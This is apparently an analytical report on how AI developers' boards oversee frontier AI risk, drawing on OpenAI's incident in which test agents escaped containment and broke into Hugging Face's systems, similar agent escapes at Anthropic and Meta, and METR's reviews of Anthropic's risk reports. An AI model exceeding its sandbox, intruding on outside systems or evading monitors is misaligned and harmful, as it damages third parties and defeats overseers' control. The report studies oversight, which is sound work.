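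The campaigners go further and question whether OpenAI followed the rule that its directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. So far, the public record does not support the conclusion that it broke this rule. The record contains no sign that any director took part in the decision, or that money influenced the on-call staff, who may simply have misjudged what they saw.

Stopping the test in June would have delayed one evaluation. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, partly because of the incident and partly because of what its next model could do. It did not restart its largest run until 28 August.

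### Who heard about it, and when

OpenAI connected its own investigation with Hugging Face's on 20 July and published a statement disclosing its role the next day. It made the connection partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some stolen credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to the attack.

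OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) credited the company's security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warnings in May and June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident two days later, and that other AI executives wanted more details. OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August and released its full report three weeks later. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It was unclear at the time whether OpenAI had told American agencies, and the FBI declined to comment to The National (2026).

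The committee's role is clear only from 21 July, when OpenAI said that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and that the committee would oversee the review of the incident. OpenAI does not say in any of its three accounts whether the committee had heard about the message board, the alert on 27 June or the decision to restart the tests. Either OpenAI had not told the committee about an important failure, or the committee was later overseeing a review that covered its own response.

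Outside reviewers have not filled this gap. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the models' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the warnings, the decision to let the test continue and the week before OpenAI realised what had happened. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs.

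The committee's power to halt a release also helped little here, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agreements with the attorneys general give the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, which could include tests like these. But the committee could have used that broader role only if someone had told it about a test that was not tied to a planned release.

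### Anthropic, Meta and the European Commission

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during its own security tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both developers had told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public. It does not mention Anthropic's directors or the trustees who elect most of them. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised directors the test reports before a release, so a security test would not have triggered that promise, just as one did not trigger OpenAI's.

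Not For Private Gain says only that Meta's models also got into another organisation's systems, after someone accidentally left them in an environment that was not closed off. It does not say whom Meta informed. The group considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three, which seems fair given how long the warnings lasted. But three developers with very different boards had similar accidents, so the design of OpenAI's board is unlikely to be the main cause.

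The Commission may find out more, because in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

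The companies could argue that the AI Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A formal finding would also leave directors more exposed to liability under Delaware law if they did not act on it. The Commission can demand documents, which might show whether either board had heard the early warnings.

### Could a committee have acted in time?

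OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its committee meets. Boeing's fairly active Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times in 31 months, about once every 41 days. Many board committees meet quarterly. If meetings are evenly spaced, the chance that one falls within a given period is the period's length divided by the gap between meetings.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Chance of a meeting, if every 41 days | Chance of a meeting, if quarterly |
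|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting (about 26 May) to the break-in (11 July) | 46 days | Certain | 51% |
| On-call decision (27 June) to the break-in | 14 days | 34% | 15% |
| Discovery of the takeover (5 July) to the restart (7 July) | 2 days | 5% | 2% |
| Break-in to OpenAI's realisation (20 July) | 9 days | 22% | 10% |

Regular meetings were frequent enough to deal with the first warning, provided that somebody had put it in the directors' papers, but far too infrequent to deal with the restart. Directors can also talk by telephone, and two days was plenty of time to call Kolter, but somebody had to recognise that the restart was a decision worth calling him about.

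OpenAI has since changed its rules for staff. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

Much depends on how "severe" is defined. The alert on 27 June came from an ordinary security tool and concerned agents that were supposed to be hacking, so a similar alert could still fall outside a poorly drawn definition. Directors can ask to approve the definition in advance, and can read a monthly list of alerts where staff let the activity continue. They could also require a call to the committee's chair before anyone restarts a test in which a model has escaped its limits.

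OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut models down automatically. On-call staff would then have as little time to intervene as directors do, and both would have to decide in advance what should trigger a shutdown.

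## Can a board oversee risks that its specialists cannot measure?

A company can decide in advance which conditions should make it shut down a model only if its staff can measure those conditions. For advanced AI they often cannot, which leads to a broader argument that ordinary risk management does not suit the technology.

Directors oversee a risk by comparing a measure of it with a limit, as a bank's board compares possible losses with the bank's capital. According to the argument that boards cannot do this for advanced AI, the measures are too weak. Much of the harm could also fall on people outside the company, so a limit based on the company's own losses would be too loose even if the measures were good. And models improve so quickly that a limit can be out of date before the board meets again. If the argument is right, a developer could follow ISO 31000 or COSO's framework faithfully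 and still approve a model that causes a disaster.

Nuclear power, aviation and banking have all dealt with parts of this problem. Their answers carry over to AI only in part.

### Where AI developers depart from established practice

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, looked for unsolved problems at each stage of the process, from planning to mitigation. They consider risk management useful for AI safety, but they argue that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems and that some newer safety practices used by developers may undermine established ones.

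The difficulties begin with planning. A conventional safety assessment starts by stating what a product is for, who will use it and where. The maker of an infusion pump can answer those questions in a page. A general-purpose model might be used to draft a contract or to search software for security holes, so its developer cannot list every use that needs checking.

In established practice, organizations also set their criteria for acceptable risk before assessing it. An aircraft maker, for example, could not justify a weak wing on the grounds that a competitor's was also weak. OpenAI, however, may relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release.

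Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems by cause: scientists do not agree on the answer, AI practice conflicts with established frameworks, or companies fail to do what everyone already agrees they should. A board can order managers to carry out an agreed practice and can choose which framework the company follows, but it cannot settle an open scientific question. The paper does not propose solutions or cover monitoring and reporting, the parts of the process that involve directors most.

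### Limits that do not need a probability

Older industries have often managed without a reliable estimate of how likely a disaster was. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Three years later, reviewers found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, and that March a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. But the safety of American reactors had never depended on that calculation alone, because regulators already required every plant to be able to cool its core after a break in its largest pipe, however unlikely that was.

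Aviation combines a numerical limit with a design rule. Guidance for airliners sets the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion per flight hour, which is too low to confirm by flying. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and an engineer can check that from the design.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, decided that banks should stop using their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against operational risk, a category that includes computer failures. It replaced the models with a simpler formula based mainly on a bank's income and past losses.

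Directors need something to compare with a limit, but it doesn't have to be a probability. An AI developer's board could require that no hacking test runs with internet access, or that a monitor is never the only safeguard protecting the company's own systems from a model. Any director can ask whether the company met such a condition.

These rules work only if somebody knows which failures matter. Boeing's MCAS relied on one sensor because the company had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would correct it within seconds. Nuclear engineers understood how a core melts, but AI researchers have a much less complete list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Backup systems may also help them less, because two monitors built on the same model may well miss the same thing, whereas two pumps from different makers seldom fail for the same reason.

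### What METR could find out at Anthropic

Anthropic accepts that its measures are imperfect. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". An eval is a test of a model, and even the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change its result.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates what directors have to work with. One part covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across all its behaviour without the company knowing, and that if such misalignment exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

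Suppose one director takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance that the misalignment exists and a 75% chance that the safeguards work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.25%. Another director who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets 2.25%, nine times as much. The company also raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". A board whose limit was "low" would have had no reason to act on either rating.

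The report lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than staff believe. Nuclear engineers don't have this problem, because inspecting a valve doesn't change how likely it is to stick.

METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

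Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

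A board that heard only the rating would have missed the most useful finding. Weak safeguards can be enough while the demands on them are light, but the board needs to know when those demands are expected to increase.

In November METR published two documents about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

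The public version of the August report stated that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anyone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was below the threshold, although its own staff considered the question open.

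The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tried to measure the acceleration directly. METR's staff had eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and a large amount of internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

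The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave rates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The threshold of two is therefore well within METR's range, much as the break-even chance of an attack was within the security team's range at the hotel-booking company.

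More access did not remove the uncertainty. METR notes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it learned more, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress.

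Some of the weakness, though, was ordinary poor work that a board could have told managers to fix. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of problems with a staff survey's sample size and questions.

### Anthropic's response

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger.

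This is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from rivals, but not from Anthropic's directors, who could read METR's full report of about 100 pages.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This is a sensible way to handle a number that nobody can measure precisely. If the plausible range includes the limit, a company can act as though it has reached it while its specialists continue to debate the exact figure.

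### Why shareholders' risk appetite may not suit the public

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion expects to earn $5 billion from releasing a model, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage to other people. The shareholders cannot lose more than their $50 billion, so their expected loss is $0.5 billion, a tenth of their expected gain. Everyone else's expected loss is $20 billion, four times the company's expected gain. A board could stay within a careful risk appetite set for its shareholders and still make the world much worse off.

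The shareholders also chose to take the risk and can spread their money across many companies. The people who might be hurt did neither.

Ziosi and colleagues trace part of this problem to the definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority for frontier AI, and they do not count accepting or transferring a risk as mitigation because neither reduces the harm. Insurance might have saved the hotel-booking company from bankruptcy, but an AI developer's insurance would not make an attack using its model less deadly.

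In nuclear power, the regulator, rather than the plant's owners, has the final say on acceptable risk to the public. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. No regulator has set a comparable figure for AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the danger in terms of harm to the public, but the company decides what probability of that harm is acceptable.

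Directors of an ordinary company have wide freedom to be cautious, but they are expected to justify their caution by the company's long-term value. Anthropic's directors have a public benefit duty, so they can set a limit based on harm to the public and defend it even if shareholders would be better off without it. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions goes further, because it requires directors to consider only the company's mission.

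The duty does not specify where directors should set the limit, nor does it improve the measurements. Outsiders also cannot enforce it, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation balance its interests. Those shareholders may have the most to gain from a fast release. OpenAI's promises to two state attorneys general are stronger in this respect because public officials can enforce them.

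### Models that change between meetings

METR tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by nearly 80% between quarterly board meetings and tenfold between annual reviews of a limit. The paper's full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

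Banks have long managed risks that change faster than their directors can review them. A trading desk can change its position thousands of times between board meetings. The board approves a limit on losses, computers check the desk's position against that limit all day, and a breach goes to a risk manager who can make the traders sell. The directors don't need to meet more often, because they have already decided what should happen after a breach.

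This works for AI when a computer can detect the breach, such as an agent reaching the internet during a closed test. It works less well for limits on what a model can do. A bank sets its limit in money, which means much the same thing each quarter, but AI developers are still revising their limits. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good scientific reasons for such changes, but if a board approves only the first version of a threshold, managers can later change it without the board's approval. Directors could keep control by requiring their consent to any change, which would add only a few decisions a year.

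### Comparing four remedies

The usual proposals for strengthening a developer's board deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| An expert director | Nobody on the board can follow up on a technical answer | Little time, and one person's view of a disputed science |
| A committee with its own technical staff | Directors depend on managers for their analysis | Weak tests, and no veto unless the charter grants one |
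| A technical authority that can block releases | Work continues when nobody can show that it is safe | No agreed standard to apply, and often no power over internal use |
| Outside evaluators who report to the board | Managers judge their own work | Access that the company can withdraw, and no power to stop anything |

An expert director would probably have asked why Anthropic's risk was low, and some studies link technical expertise on boards with fewer data breaches. But experts disagree far more about AI than about patching software. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones notes that he was speaking personally, and that even most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are more likely a few years away. A board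 with one expert hears one side of that dispute, and the other directors may not realise that other experts disagree.

A committee's own staff could present both sides, rerun important tests and compare the public version of a risk report with the private one. This need not cost much. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. But the staff would still use the same imperfect tests as everyone else, and they might hope to join the company's research teams.

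A technical authority like the one proposed for NASA matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic may have moved toward one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's current policy gives executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "veto points" on big advances in capability, although the company can rewrite the policy at any time.

But authority over releases alone would miss much of the danger. The speed-up METR measured comes largely from models Anthropic uses inside the company, and the Hugging Face break-in began with an internal test. Whoever held the authority would also need a say over internal use, which researchers would resent far more than control over releases because it would interrupt their daily work. They would also have to decide without an agreed standard, and might block either too much or almost nothing.

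Outside evaluators can make comparisons that one company's staff cannot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

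*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right about authority. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to change its practices, while METR needs Anthropic's permission. Independence is a closer question. METR takes no payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and it disclosed that one of the assessment's co-authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR's staff were also willing to publish criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed.

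Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, so evaluators should for now investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

That would conflict with having evaluators report only to the board. A board committee could avoid most of the conflict by hiring the evaluator itself, receiving the complete report and making managers justify each passage they want to remove before publication. Publishing the rest would also help the directors, because outside scientists could tell them if the evaluator was incompetent or too friendly to the company.
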